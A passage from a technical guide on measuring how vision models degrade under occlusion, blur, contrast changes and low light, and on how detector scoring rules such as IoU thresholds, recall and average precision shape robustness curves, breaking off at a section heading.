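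Another five volunteers saw objects behind regular patterns of squares, from 1 to 16 pixels wide, that hid 25%, 50% or 75% of the picture. Swin-B fell furthest behind people when the squares were 4 pixels wide or smaller, and there was little difference between the model and people at 16 pixels. Because the pattern covered the picture evenly, it hid about the same share of the object as of the picture, so only the size of the squares changed within each percentage.

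The researchers attribute this to the transformer's patches, which are typically 4 pixels wide in Swin. A large occluder covers some patches completely and leaves others clear, so the network can ignore the covered ones. Fine dots cover part of every patch. ViT-B's attention maps fit this account, showing much less attention to the visible parts of the object when the dots were small.

IRUO's best model did worst relative to people under diffuse occlusion, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Each experiment collected only 250 human answers. If these were spread evenly over the three kinds of occluder and four levels, each point rests on about 20 answers, with an uncertainty of roughly ten percentage points. The result is still a good reason to test diffuse occluders, such as fences and foliage, separately from solid ones.

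### Blur

Most blur sweeps use Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A pixel at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). The axis shows σ, measured in pixels, and a larger σ means more blur.

The same σ degrades small objects more than large ones. A σ of 4 pixels is 10% of the height of a 40-pixel pedestrian but 2% of the height of a 200-pixel one. It halves the contrast of stripes that repeat every 21 pixels and weakens finer stripes even more. The small pedestrian spans about two of these repeats, so little more than a smudge remains. The large one spans more than nine, so its head, arms and legs remain visible. If a test set contains both, each point on the curve mixes an easy task with a nearly impossible one. Dividing σ by the height of the object gives a fairer axis.

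Resizing causes a similar problem. Many networks accept only small pictures, so the software shrinks each photograph first. If a tester blurs a 1,000-pixel photograph with σ = 4 and the software then reduces it to 250 pixels, the remaining blur has σ = 1. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) resizes and crops every image before blurring it, to avoid weakening the blur.

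The axis also leaves out blur already in the photograph. The standard deviations of Gaussian blurs combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding σ = 4 to a photograph that already has σ = 3 gives a total of 5. The tester plots the result at 4, alongside sharp photographs whose total is 4.

Real cameras rarely produce Gaussian blur. In simple optics, an out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into an evenly filled disc, so the disc's size is the natural unit for defocus blur. When the camera or the object moves, each point becomes a streak, so motion blur has to be described by both length and direction. Horizontal motion, for example, blurs the upright edges of a lamp post but barely affects a level kerb.

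A disc blur with a radius of 8 pixels and a Gaussian blur with σ = 4 have the same standard deviation in any direction. But the disc completely removes stripes that repeat every 13 pixels, while the Gaussian leaves them 16% of their contrast. Two networks that rely on different details could therefore rank differently under the two blurs. The study of optical aberrations tests for this by matching the blur from several lens faults to a disc of each size and checking whether the models keep their order.

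### Contrast

Editing software usually changes contrast by moving every pixel towards or away from a middle value:

new value = m + c × (old value − m)

Here m is the middle value, often the mean brightness of the picture, and c is the contrast factor. Setting c = 1 leaves the picture unchanged, c = 0 turns it a uniform grey, and values above 1 raise the contrast. The choice of m matters because reducing c around a fixed mid-grey, instead of the picture's own mean, also brightens a dark picture.

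The factor c measures only the change in contrast. RMS contrast measures how much contrast a picture has, and is the standard deviation of the pixel values, often divided by their mean. With c = 0.5, a crisp photograph may drop from an RMS contrast of 0.30 to 0.15 and a hazy one from 0.10 to 0.05. The two altered photographs would have the same position on an axis of c but be far apart on an axis of RMS contrast.

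Klein, Eleftheriou and colleagues give two other common measures of contrast in *Evaluation of image quality metrics designed for DRI tasks with automotive cameras*. Both compare two regions, A and B. Michelson contrast is |A − B|/(A + B), and suits regions of similar size. Weber contrast is |A − B|/B, and suits a small object A on a large background B. Michelson contrast also works well for gratings like those of Foley and Legge, where A and B are the brightest and darkest points of the stripes. It is a poor measure for a whole photograph, since one black pixel and one white pixel are enough to give the maximum value of 1. RMS contrast can be high even when an object is hard to see. For example, a bright window can raise the RMS contrast of a picture in which a black cat on a dark sofa is almost invisible.

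Raising contrast can cause clipping, but lowering it doesn't. Most image files store values from 0 to 255. In a picture with a mean of 120, doubling the contrast would move a pixel from 200 to 280 and another from 230 to 340. The software clips both to 255, and the difference between them is permanently lost. Halving the contrast moves the same pixels to 160 and 175, and doubling it again restores the originals. Lowering contrast removes detail only at very low levels, where rounding merges many different values. At c = 0.02, the full range shrinks to about six shades of grey.

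RichardWebster and colleagues found that their networks failed quickly when contrast rose but kept working until it was very low. Clipping is a likely reason. If so, raising and lowering the contrast tested different things, because raising it destroyed information while lowering it mostly rescaled the pixel values.

### Editing a finished image and changing the capture

All of the perturbations above are applied to a finished picture. In a real camera, bad conditions act earlier, while the camera is gathering light, and a single change at that stage can have several effects. A slower shutter lets in more light but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture also lets in more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus. Raising the ISO setting brightens the picture and can add noise. A sweep over shutter speed is therefore realistic but hard to interpret, because brightness and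 blur change together.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested whether models that tolerate edited images also tolerate captured ones. They showed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen about 202,000 times, with the ceiling lamps on or off and many combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture.

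They then trained a ResNet-50 further with heavy digital editing of its training images. Compared with lighter editing, this raised its accuracy on digitally damaged pictures from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered its accuracy on pictures captured with a camera from 50.4% to 49.1%.

Changing only the camera settings could greatly reduce recognition accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 86.3% of the original photographs, 80.1% of those taken with the best manual setting, and only 32.2% of those taken with the camera's automatic exposure. But the screen showing the pictures gives off its own light, so the subject stayed lit when the lamps were off, and the still pictures could not produce motion blur. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a successor dataset that uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, which is closer to an ordinary scene.

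In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They scored each model on artificially damaged pictures and on photographs taken at night or in rain, snow or fog, then calculated the correlation between the two scores across models. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict the other.

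| Edited condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds of damage | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that researchers need not photograph bad conditions, which is too optimistic for anyone who cares about a particular condition. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, which suggests that a high correlation partly reflects how good a model is in general. The overall correlation also doesn't help in placing a threshold, because it doesn't show whether a given amount of artificial fog does as much harm as a given amount of real fog. The researchers used only the middle of five strengths, which gives a single point on each curve.

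### Does tolerance of low contrast help in the dark?

Night was the worst match in that comparison, which casts doubt on RichardWebster and colleagues' use of digitally lowered contrast to draw conclusions about driving in the dark.

Darkness and low contrast are different. A camera sensor counts the electrons that light releases in each pixel. Even in steady light, the count varies at random, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of its average. Suppose a coat releases 10,000 electrons per pixel and the wall behind it 8,000. The difference of 2,000 is about 15 times the standard deviation of that difference, so the coat stands out. With a thousandth of the light, the contrast is the same, but the counts average 10 and 8. The difference of 2 is less than half its standard deviation, and the edge of the coat disappears in the noise.

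The Michelson contrast between coat and wall is 0.11 in both cases, since darkness doesn't change it but only leaves less light to measure it with. Digital editing instead reduces the difference between coat and wall, along with the noise in the photograph, so the coat stands out from the noise as clearly as before until rounding sets in.

Klein and colleagues at the camera-testing company DXOMARK varied light and contrast separately. They simulated photographs of 30 number plates at each of 230 combinations of light and contrast, and counted how many plates a neural network read without a mistake. It read most plates when both light and contrast were high, and none when both were low. A noisier sensor made results worse, and character size had a large effect. Plotting accuracy against contrast alone would leave out most of these effects.

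*Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. The team worked with raw files, which hold the sensor's measurements before the camera turns them into an ordinary picture. Their program converts a raw file into electron counts, reduces the counts to simulate weaker light, including its random variation, and converts them back. They simulated a series of light levels for pictures of 500 well-lit people, and ran a detector trained on raw photographs on the results.

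The detector's average precision, a score that falls with both missed people and false alarms, dropped from 30% at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10% or less at 10 electrons. Below 3.5 electrons, it detected no people. In this sweep, the program did not raise the gain to brighten dark images, which a camera would do. Some of the loss may come from very low pixel values rather than noise, so the detector could do better with a camera that adjusts its gain.

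This failure did not show up in real photographs. When Pais and colleagues grouped the people in the original test set by how brightly lit they were, the detector did about equally well in every group. But fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people were imaged at less than 100 electrons per pixel, so the darkest group had to cover a wide range of light levels.

The researchers also checked their simulation against real dark photographs. They paired people in bright photographs with people of similar size in dark ones, then darkened the bright photographs to match, this time with the gain adjusted. The detector's scores on these were close to those on the real dark photographs. The match was worse when the researchers only scaled every pixel down, without modelling the noise. Even with the noise modelled, scores differed when a detection had to fit the person's outline very closely. The simulation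 may explain this difference, or the people who drew the boxes may have been less accurate on the dark photographs.

A camera can lose more detail when it turns the sensor's measurements into an ordinary picture. *Dark-ISP* (2025) reports that most detection methods did better on real dark photographs when given the raw data than when given the compressed version.

The lowered-contrast curve for the five networks from PsyPhy is not evidence that they would do better than a human driver at night. They might, but none of these studies tested them at night. A curve for night driving needs the light level on its axis, in electrons per pixel or a similar unit, and images whose noise grows as the light fades.

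### Perturbations computed from a lens and a sensor

Pais and colleagues simulated only the sensor of a camera. Other programs simulate the lens too, so the tester can set the distance to the object or the quality of the lens, and the program calculates the blur and noise. Klein and colleagues' simulation follows the order of events in a camera. It sets the target's size in the picture, sets the exposure, blurs the picture as a lens would, adds sensor noise, and finally applies the smoothing and sharpening that a camera applies to its pictures.

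Plotting accuracy against distance gives an axis in units that an engineer can use. In a camera with an 8-millimetre lens and pixels 4 micrometres wide, a person 1.7 metres tall is 68 pixels high at 50 metres and 34 pixels high at 100 metres. If a detector fails at 80 metres, the engineer can compare that with a car's stopping distance. A threshold of σ = 4 would be much harder to use. But distance changes several things together, including the person's size in the image and the amount of haze, so the curve does not show which of them caused the failure.

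The order in which blur and noise are added affects the result. In a camera, the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, so an out-of-focus photograph is still grainy. Blurring a finished photograph also smooths away the grain. Gaussian blur with σ = 4 reduces noise that is independent from pixel to pixel to about a fourteenth of its strength, leaving the picture less grainy than an out-of-focus photograph with similar blur. A simulation that starts from finished photographs also includes the blur and noise of the camera that took them.

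NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026), a page on the open-source toolkit's limits, warns that applying blur and noise one after the other may not match conditions in which they occur together. It calls the toolkit's perturbations "indicative rather than authoritative", and their comparison with real degraded photographs was still under way in February 2026. It recommends the toolkit for early screening and for comparing models, but advises against relying on it for precise predictions of performance in use.

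### Linear and logarithmic axes

Two testers can agree on the perturbation and its unit but disagree about how to space the values along the axis. Suppose they blur the same images with σ from 1 to 8. Model A's accuracy is 0.9 for σ below 2.83 and 0.3 above it, while Model B's accuracy is 0.5 throughout.

On a linear axis, each pixel of σ takes up the same length. Model A's accuracy is 0.9 from σ = 1 to 2.83, which is 26% of the range from 1 to 8, and 0.3 over the rest, so its average accuracy is 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.3 = 0.46. On a logarithmic axis, each doubling of σ takes up the same length. The range from 1 to 8 covers three doublings, and 2.83 is halfway along it, so the average rises to 0.60. Plotting σ², the variance of the blur, would give a third average.

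| Axis | Share of the axis where A scores 0.9 | Average for A | Average for B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log σ | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| σ | 26% | 0.46 | 0.50 | B |
| σ² | 11% | 0.37 | 0.50 | B |

The rows use the same models and images and differ only in the weight given to mild and strong blur. The linear average predicts accuracy in use if every σ between 1 and 8 is equally common, and the logarithmic average does if σ between 1 and 2 is as common as σ between 4 and 8. A tester who knows how often each level of blur occurs can use those frequencies as weights and ignore the spacing of the axis. The average also depends on the spacing when the axis is scaled by visible damage, and it changes with the bounds of the sweep.

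A tester can choose a scale without noticing. PsyPhy's 200 levels are log-spaced, so a plain average of the accuracies is an average over a logarithmic scale, even if the curve is plotted on a linear axis. The slope also depends on the scale. If a model loses ten points of accuracy with every doubling of σ, its curve is straight on a logarithmic axis but starts steep and then flattens on a linear one, so strong blur appears to do less harm.

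Model A fails at σ = 2.83 on all three axes. This value appears at a different position on each plot, but a tester who reads it off and reports it with its unit will get the same threshold from any of them.

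## Drawing the curve for an object detector

A tester who moves from a classifier to an object detector can keep the same horizontal axis but has to change the vertical one. A classifier gives one answer per image, which is either right or wrong. A detector can return any number of boxes, each with a position, label and confidence score.

### Why a detector has no single accuracy

A detector can miss an object, put the box in the wrong place, give it the wrong label, or draw a box where there is nothing. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026), which tests a robot's screw detector, also lists conflicting boxes for the same object. A percentage of correct answers can't be calculated, because the total would include every place where the detector correctly drew no box, and nobody can count those.

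A single perturbation can cause several of these errors. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) tested detectors on video frames that differed slightly from easier neighbouring frames. Scores fell by 12 to 15 points, and by about as much when the boxes were scored only on position, so wrong labels alone can't explain the drop.

To score a detector, the software first discards every box below the confidence threshold. It then takes the remaining boxes in order of confidence and tries to match each to a true box that a person drew. Two boxes match if they overlap enough, measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If a box 100 pixels square sits 20 pixels to the right of a true box of the same size, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. At 40 pixels, it is 0.43. Most tests require an IoU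 of at least 0.5.

Each true box can match only one detection. A matched detection is a hit, an unmatched true box is a miss, and an unmatched detection is a false alarm. Recall is the share of true objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of its detections that were hits.

### Recall and false alarms

Recall at a fixed confidence threshold is the measure most similar to the accuracy on a classifier's curve, because it is the share of objects that a working system would find. But the tester can raise it by accepting less confident boxes. The invented figures below are for one detector detecting people in the same pictures at two confidence thresholds.

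| Share of each person hidden | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, confidence threshold 0.6 | 90% | 80% | 55% | 25% | 5% |
| Recall, confidence threshold 0.2 | 97% | 93% | 80% | 55% | 25% |
| False alarms per image, confidence threshold 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| False alarms per image, confidence threshold 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If we draw straight lines between the points, recall falls to 50% when 43% of the person is hidden at the stricter setting, and when 63% is hidden at the looser one. Both curves come from the same detector, but the looser setting produces fifteen times as many false alarms. The tester has to plot false alarms as well as recall, because the recall curves alone would look like those of two detectors, one much better with occlusion.

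The confidence threshold plays the same role as an observer's willingness to say "yes" in a yes/no task. It also means a detector has no fixed chance level. A program that covered the picture with thousands of random boxes would find some of the objects, and it would find more if it drew more boxes.

Precision is a common alternative to false alarms per image, but it depends on how many objects the pictures contain. If the test pictures above have two people each, then at 40% occlusion and the looser setting the detector makes 1.6 hits and 1.5 false alarms per image, a precision of 52%. On a search flight with one person in every hundred images, the same detector would still make about 1.5 false alarms per image, but only about one box in 190 would contain a person. False alarms per image are easier to apply to new scenes, especially if the tester also counts them on empty ones.

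False alarms don't always stay level along the axis. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors on SARD and HERIDAL, two sets of drone photographs of people. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11 are convolutional networks, and RT-DETR is a transformer. The study simulated nine conditions, including smoke, rain, glare and low light, at three strengths each. With the clean images, that gave 168 combinations of condition, strength, detector and dataset.

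Under the strongest glare, Faster R-CNN's recall on SARD fell from 0.879 to 0.629. Its false alarms rose from 33 to 655 over 862 images, or from 0.04 to 0.76 per image, and its precision dropped from 0.967 to 0.513. A recall curve would have shown the missed people but not the extra false boxes that someone has to check.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose each confidence threshold on clean images and kept it for every condition. They argue that a search team has to commit to one threshold before a flight, so results obtained with the best threshold for each condition would describe a system nobody can use. That seems right unless the drone can measure the condition and adjust the threshold in flight.

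### Average precision

Average precision combines hits and false alarms over all confidence thresholds. The software lowers the threshold to admit one more box at a time and calculates precision and recall at each step. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

Suppose the pictures contain four people, and the detector returns four boxes. From most to least confident, they are a hit, a hit, a false alarm and a hit. Precision is 1 at the first two hits and 0.75 at the third. Each hit raises recall by a quarter, and the person the detector missed adds nothing, so average precision is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69.

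Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision over all object classes. Researchers write mAP50 when a match needs an IoU of at least 0.5, and mAP50:95 when they average mAP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. An mAP of 0.6 doesn't mean the detector found 60% of the objects.

Average precision depends on the order of the confidence scores but not on their size. If haze halved every score, average precision would stay the same, while recall at a confidence threshold of 0.6 would fall to zero. Average precision measures how well the detector separates objects from background, while recall at a fixed threshold measures the share of objects a user would detect at that setting. Comparing the two can reveal why a detector failed.

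In AegisBench's strongest low-light condition, which left about 1/22 of the light, none of the three detectors found anybody in either set of photographs. Average precision was 0.01 or lower, so lowering the confidence threshold would hardly have helped. In the mildest condition, which left a third of the light, RT-DETR kept 29% of its recall on SARD but 45% of its average precision. It probably still drew boxes around some of the people it no longer detected, but with scores that had fallen below the confidence threshold.

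The difference was larger after Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 further on pictures darkened to the two milder levels. In the strongest condition, its recall rose from zero to 0.188 and its average precision to 0.368. Average precision can't exceed the highest recall the detector reaches at any threshold. This detector could therefore have found at least 37% of the people, about twice as many as it did, by allowing more false alarms.

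### A cliff made by the scoring rule

A recall curve for occlusion can drop suddenly even if the detector finds every object. Suppose a standing person is 60 pixels wide and 180 pixels high, and the true box covers the whole body. A hedge hides the legs, and the detector draws a perfect box around the part that shows. This box lies entirely inside the true one, so the area they share is the visible box, and the area they cover together is the full box:

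IoU = area of visible box / area of full box

*SADet* (2020), a pedestrian detector, calls this fraction the visible ratio. If the hedge is 80 pixels high, the IoU is 100/180 = 0.56 and the detection is a hit. If the hedge is 100 pixels high, the IoU is 80/180 = 0.44 and the detection is a miss. Among people the detector boxes this way, recall falls from 100% to zero once more than half of the box is hidden, even though the detector still found them all.

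Each of these detections also counts as a false alarm, because it matches no true box. So if recall falls suddenly and the number of false alarms rises equally, the scoring rule may be responsible.

The cliff is harder to recognize with mAP50:95, which splits it into a series of smaller drops. A detector that boxed every visible part perfectly and made no other errors would score 0.8 with 12% of each box hidden, 0.4 with 32% hidden, 0.1 with 48% hidden and zero beyond half. A tester could easily conclude that the detector gets gradually worse at finding objects as more of them is hidden.

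Sweeps with pasted occluders are especially prone to this error, because the true boxes usually predate the occluders. The cliff doesn't appear if the detector has learned to estimate the full extent of a hidden body. *V2F-Net* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), for example, first boxes the visible part of a pedestrian and then works out the full box. But a detector that draws whole bodies has the reverse problem if the true boxes cover only the visible parts.

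The formula also measures boxes, and the visible share of a box can differ a lot from the visible share of the body. A lamp post may hide the middle of a person but leave both shoulders in view, so the visible box is still as wide as the body. *Imagine the Unseen* (2024) points out that a single rectangle often can't describe what remains visible when another pedestrian stands in front. A fence and a wall that hide the same share of a person can therefore produce different curves only because the fence leaves the outer edges visible.

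Xiang and colleagues' results suggest how much the overlap rule can matter. They scored one detector on full boxes and another on visible boxes, each against true boxes of the same kind. When they relaxed the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.1, the miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, fell from 49% to 36% for full boxes and from 54% to 29% for visible ones. Many of the people missed at 0.5 had a box that overlapped them but fitted badly. Some of the gain may be spurious, since in a crowd a loose rule can accept a box that belongs to a neighbour.

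A tester can check for the problem by redrawing the curve with an IoU threshold of 0.1. If the sharp drop in accuracy moves from 50% hidden to about 90%, the scoring rule caused it. A better solution than lowering the threshold is to record both a full box and a visible box for every object and accept a detection that fits either.

Outlines that follow an object's shape have a related problem. *Real-VAS* (2026) tests how well models outline whole objects in video, including the hidden parts. SAM 2, which outlines only what is visible, had a mean IoU of 0.621 over all pixels but 0.066 over the hidden ones. The overall score was much higher because it included many visible pixels, which are easier to outline.

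### Searching for hidden people from the air

The overlap rule also affects scores for people. *Psych-Occlusion* (Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2024) asked people recruited online to find a person in drone photographs. The photographs came from *NOMAD* (Russell Bernal, Scheirer and Cleland-Huang, 2023), an earlier collection by the same group, in which a drone filmed 100 actors from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 metres as they walked, lay down and hid behind obstacles. Annotators gave each body part a percentage, added up the percentages for the visible parts, and put the total into one of ten visibility bands.

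For the experiment, the researchers picked one picture of each actor for every combination of distance and visibility. Some combinations were missing, which left 4,883 pictures. They made 500 surveys, each with ten of these pictures and three easy ones to check that the participant was paying attention. Participants moved a round magnifying glass over each picture and pressed a key when it was over the person. The glass's last position was their answer.

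People did worse as distance and occlusion increased. The researchers scored them twice, first counting any overlap between the circle and the true box as correct, then requiring an IoU above 0.5. Scores were much lower under the second rule because people had centred the glass on the person without trying to fit the circle to the body. A circle 200 pixels across that contains a box of 20 by 40 pixels has an IoU of 0.025. In one example from the study, the person was inside the circle and the IoU was 0.004.

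The looser rule suits a search, where knowing where to look is enough, but it gives some credit for guessing. If the circle covers 5% of the picture, a participant who placed it at random would touch a small person at least one time in twenty, and more often with a wider circle.

Average precision, which the researchers used to score both people and the detector, can understate people's accuracy. A participant gives one answer per picture and no confidence score. If 80% of the answers are right, precision and recall are both 0.8, but average precision on the usual definition is about 0.64. Reporting the percentage of answers people got right is safer.

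Russell Bernal and colleagues then trained RetinaNet, a convolutional detector, on pictures of 80 of the actors and tested it on about 4,000 pictures of ten others. They compared the usual training with a version that put more weight on getting the centre of the box right and was more lenient at distances and visibility levels where people had done badly. Over five runs of each, the new version did better at 70 metres and no worse close up. Both versions did poorly beyond 10 metres when less than half of the body was visible. A mismatch between kinds of box probably doesn't explain this, since RetinaNet was trained on NOMAD's own boxes.

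Participants knew that every picture contained somebody, so a wrong answer could only be a wrong location. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often people would raise a false alarm over an empty field. A follow-up could measure false alarms for both people and detectors using NOMAD's 500 short videos filmed with the actor out of view.

### Plotting raw confidence

Raw confidence is the easiest quantity to plot because it needs no ground-truth boxes. *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness* (Premakumara, Jalaian and colleagues, 2023) plots the confidence of four detectors, alongside mAP, against blur, brightness and pixel damage. In its examples, confidence fell as the perturbation grew. But a confidence curve doesn't show whether the detections are correct, since a box on the wrong object can also have a high score.

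*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, July 2026) tested whether a detector's confidence falls when the target disappears from view. Each simulated scene had a soup can, a milk carton or a can of tomato sauce on a table behind a wall of 3, 6, 9 or 12 other food items. There were 25 scenes for each combination of target and number of items, or 300 in total. The study counted the target as visible if the simulator found that the camera could see at least 40 of its pixels.

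The three models, Grounding DINO, OWLv2 and SAM 3, search for whatever a short text names. Confidence was the score of the best box for Grounding DINO and OWLv2, while for SAM 3 it was a separate score for whether the named object was present. The confidence figures below come from a second set of scenes, with the same settings as those used for the visibility figures.

| Items in front of the target | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
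|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with the target visible | 100% | 100% | 67% | 12% |
| Grounding DINO, mean confidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| OWLv2, mean confidence | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| SAM 3, mean confidence | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The correlation between confidence and the logarithm of the visible pixel count was 0.45 for OWLv2 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.51), 0.25 for SAM 3 (0.17 to 0.32) and 0.00 for Grounding DINO (−0.12 to 0.14). Grounding DINO's boxes were on other items of the same kind, but a curve of its confidence would be flat, and a reader might conclude from it that occlusion didn't affect the model.

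Even OWLv2's correlation was too weak to be much use for deciding whether the target was in view. The study set a confidence threshold for each model that kept at least 95% of the scenes with a visible target. With twelve items in the way, OWLv2 still passed its threshold in 95% of scenes and Grounding DINO in 85%, so a robot that moved its camera only when confidence was low would usually have left it where it was. Moving the camera raised the target's true visibility by 88 percentage points, but the share of scenes with the target found, judged by Grounding DINO's confidence, rose by only 8 points.

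The study also measured the share of confident detections that were on the target, again requiring an IoU above 0.5. From the lightest to the heaviest occlusion, this share fell from 100% to zero for OWLv2 and SAM 3, and from 29% to zero for Grounding DINO. The zeros are less striking than they look because hardly any of the target was visible in most scenes at the heaviest level. The true outline also covered only the visible pixels, so a detector that correctly drew a box around the whole can would have failed too.

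It is also debatable whether the models made a mistake, because the text named a kind of object and another object of that kind was in view. An ordinary detection benchmark could have counted the box as correct, but it is an error for a robot that has to pick up one particular can.

The number of items is an imperfect measure of occlusion, since adding items also makes the scene more cluttered. Placing the items in a ring around the target separated the two effects, because the target stayed in view in nearly every scene. As the number of items in the ring increased, the share of scenes in which Grounding DINO passed its confidence threshold fell from 100% to about 40%, whereas confidence stayed high when the target was hidden.

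In real video, Grounding DINO's confidence had a correlation of 0.29 with the object's visible area, measured over 2,898 frames from 40 clips. In the 138 frames where this area was below 30% of its usual value for the clip, the detector reported the object 99% of the time, but 94% of those boxes were off the target. The study attributes the misses to other objects of the same kind. However, 99 of the 138 frames came from clips with only one such object, and the box landed on it in 8% of them. The overlap rule may be part of the reason, since a box around an entire object that is mostly hidden would also count as a miss.

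### Corruption benchmarks for detectors

Most published curves for detectors come from benchmarks that damage a standard set of photographs at a few numbered levels. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) brought together 59 kinds of damage from three research traditions. They applied each at five levels to 5,000 COCO pictures of everyday scenes and plotted how much of its mAP50:95 the YOLOv10-m detector lost.

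Damage at level 3 could range from barely measurable to severe, depending on the kind. A higher level didn't always mean more measured damage, either. Elastic transform, which distorts a picture like a rubber sheet, scored 0.511 at level 2 and 0.207 at level 3 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. A detector that seems to recover between those levels may have received an easier picture. Becker and colleagues recommend reporting the measured damage beside each level, but they warn that it doesn't measure how hard the picture has become for a detector.

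Elastic transform also creates misses through the scoring, because it moves the objects in the picture but leaves the true boxes where they were. A detector that locates an object at its new position therefore loses overlap with the true box. Any perturbation that shifts, stretches or bends the picture should be applied to the true boxes too.

Irregularities in the curve tend to disappear when a benchmark averages over many kinds of damage. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) mixed different corruptions on COCO, and the mAP of four detectors (three YOLO models and RT-DETR) fell steadily with each corruption level.

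The type of camera also matters. *WiSE-OD* (2025) tested detectors on damaged infrared pictures and found that changes in contrast seemed to harm detection more than in ordinary photographs. It suggests that this is because infrared pictures have little contrast to begin with.

AegisBench shows what happens when a perturbation level is not scaled to the size of the object. Its strongest motion blur is 100 pixels long on the large HERIDAL images and 16 pixels long on the small SARD ones, though most people in both datasets are a similar size in pixels. Recall was between 0.33 and 0.48 on SARD and almost zero on HERIDAL. Vinaykumar and Kamasani rightly warn against attributing this difference to the drone's altitude.

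### The Natural Robustness Toolkit

NRTK keeps the perturbation separate from the model, the images and the metric, so a tester can replace blur with haze and leave the rest alone. Its perturbation factory produces the series of levels. OpenTeams' *NRTK Tutorial* shows a sweep over five levels of blur, scored by mAP50, and warns that varying several settings at once multiplies the work. Three settings with five values each require 125 passes through all the images.

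*How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, an April 2026 tutorial by two Kitware engineers, RichardWebster and Veenhuis, applies NRTK to a single drone photograph of a street. They ran a small detector, YOLO11n, on the clean picture and got 23 boxes, 15 of them for cars. They then added haze at 30 levels, reran the detector at each level, and used mAP50 to compare the new boxes with the original 23. The score starts at exactly 1.0 and falls almost in a straight line to zero at a haze factor of about 2.5.

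This measures consistency rather than correctness, because the detector's own output on the clean picture replaces the true boxes. Suppose a street has ten cars, and on the clean picture the detector finds six and also draws boxes on two bins. If it draws the same eight boxes in light haze, it scores 1.0 despite four missed cars and two false alarms. If it stops boxing the bins in the haze, the detector has improved, but its score drops to 0.75. If it finds a seventh car, that car counts as a false alarm.

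RichardWebster and Veenhuis say they are asking whether performance holds up, not whether the model can find objects. Their method suits a first look at new pictures because it needs no hand-drawn boxes and shows where the output begins to change. It can't show which of two detectors is better, because every detector starts at 1.0, however poor it is on the clean picture. Similarly, every network started at 100% when PsyPhy's matching task compared a picture with its own original.

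One photograph also can't support a general limit on haze, and the tutorial recommends using a more representative set. The nearer objects, near the bottom of the picture, probably lasted longer because they were larger. The tutorial instead attributes this to a depth map that put the thickest fog at the horizon, but the printed code never passes a depth map to the haze function.

NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, a guide to reading the curves, advises testers to sweep over conditions the system will meet in operation and to decide before the test how large a drop in performance they can accept. A 2% drop might not matter for counting vehicles but could matter a great deal for spotting a threat. Where the curves of two models cross, the guide recommends considering which side of the crossing matters more in operation.

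When two detectors' curves cross, the crossing may depend on the confidence threshold, which should be checked first. On AegisBench's clean SARD pictures, YOLOv11 had slightly higher recall than Faster R-CNN, 0.891 against 0.879. In the mildest low light, the order reversed, with 0.184 for YOLOv11 and 0.419 for Faster R-CNN. Average precision, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, also reversed. YOLOv11 led by 0.928 to 0.896 on the clean pictures and trailed by 0.247 to 0.546 in the mildest low light. Faster R-CNN is therefore the better choice of the two for a search team that flies at dusk, although neither would find anyone in the darkest condition.

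## Fitting a curve, reading off a threshold and stating the uncertainty

A sweep produces separate points, and the tester still has to get a threshold from them. Suppose a classifier with sixteen categories gets 95% of 200 clean images right, and a blur sweep over the same images gives these invented results:

| Blur, σ in pixels | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images right, out of 200 | 184 | 160 | 92 | 24 |
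| Accuracy | 92% | 80% | 46% | 12% |

Accuracy passes 50% somewhere between σ = 2 and σ = 4. The simplest way to estimate the threshold is to join those two points with a straight line. Accuracy falls by 34 percentage points between them and reaches 50% after the first 30, which is 88% of the way. That point is σ = 3.8 on a linear axis and 2 × 2^0.88, or 3.7, on a logarithmic one. The scale of the axis therefore affects an interpolated threshold, though only slightly when the levels are close together.

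Interpolation uses two of the four points, so a few unusual images at either level can shift the estimated threshold. Fitting a curve to all four points gives a steadier estimate, but the tester has to make an assumption about the curve's shape.

### Three ways to draw the line

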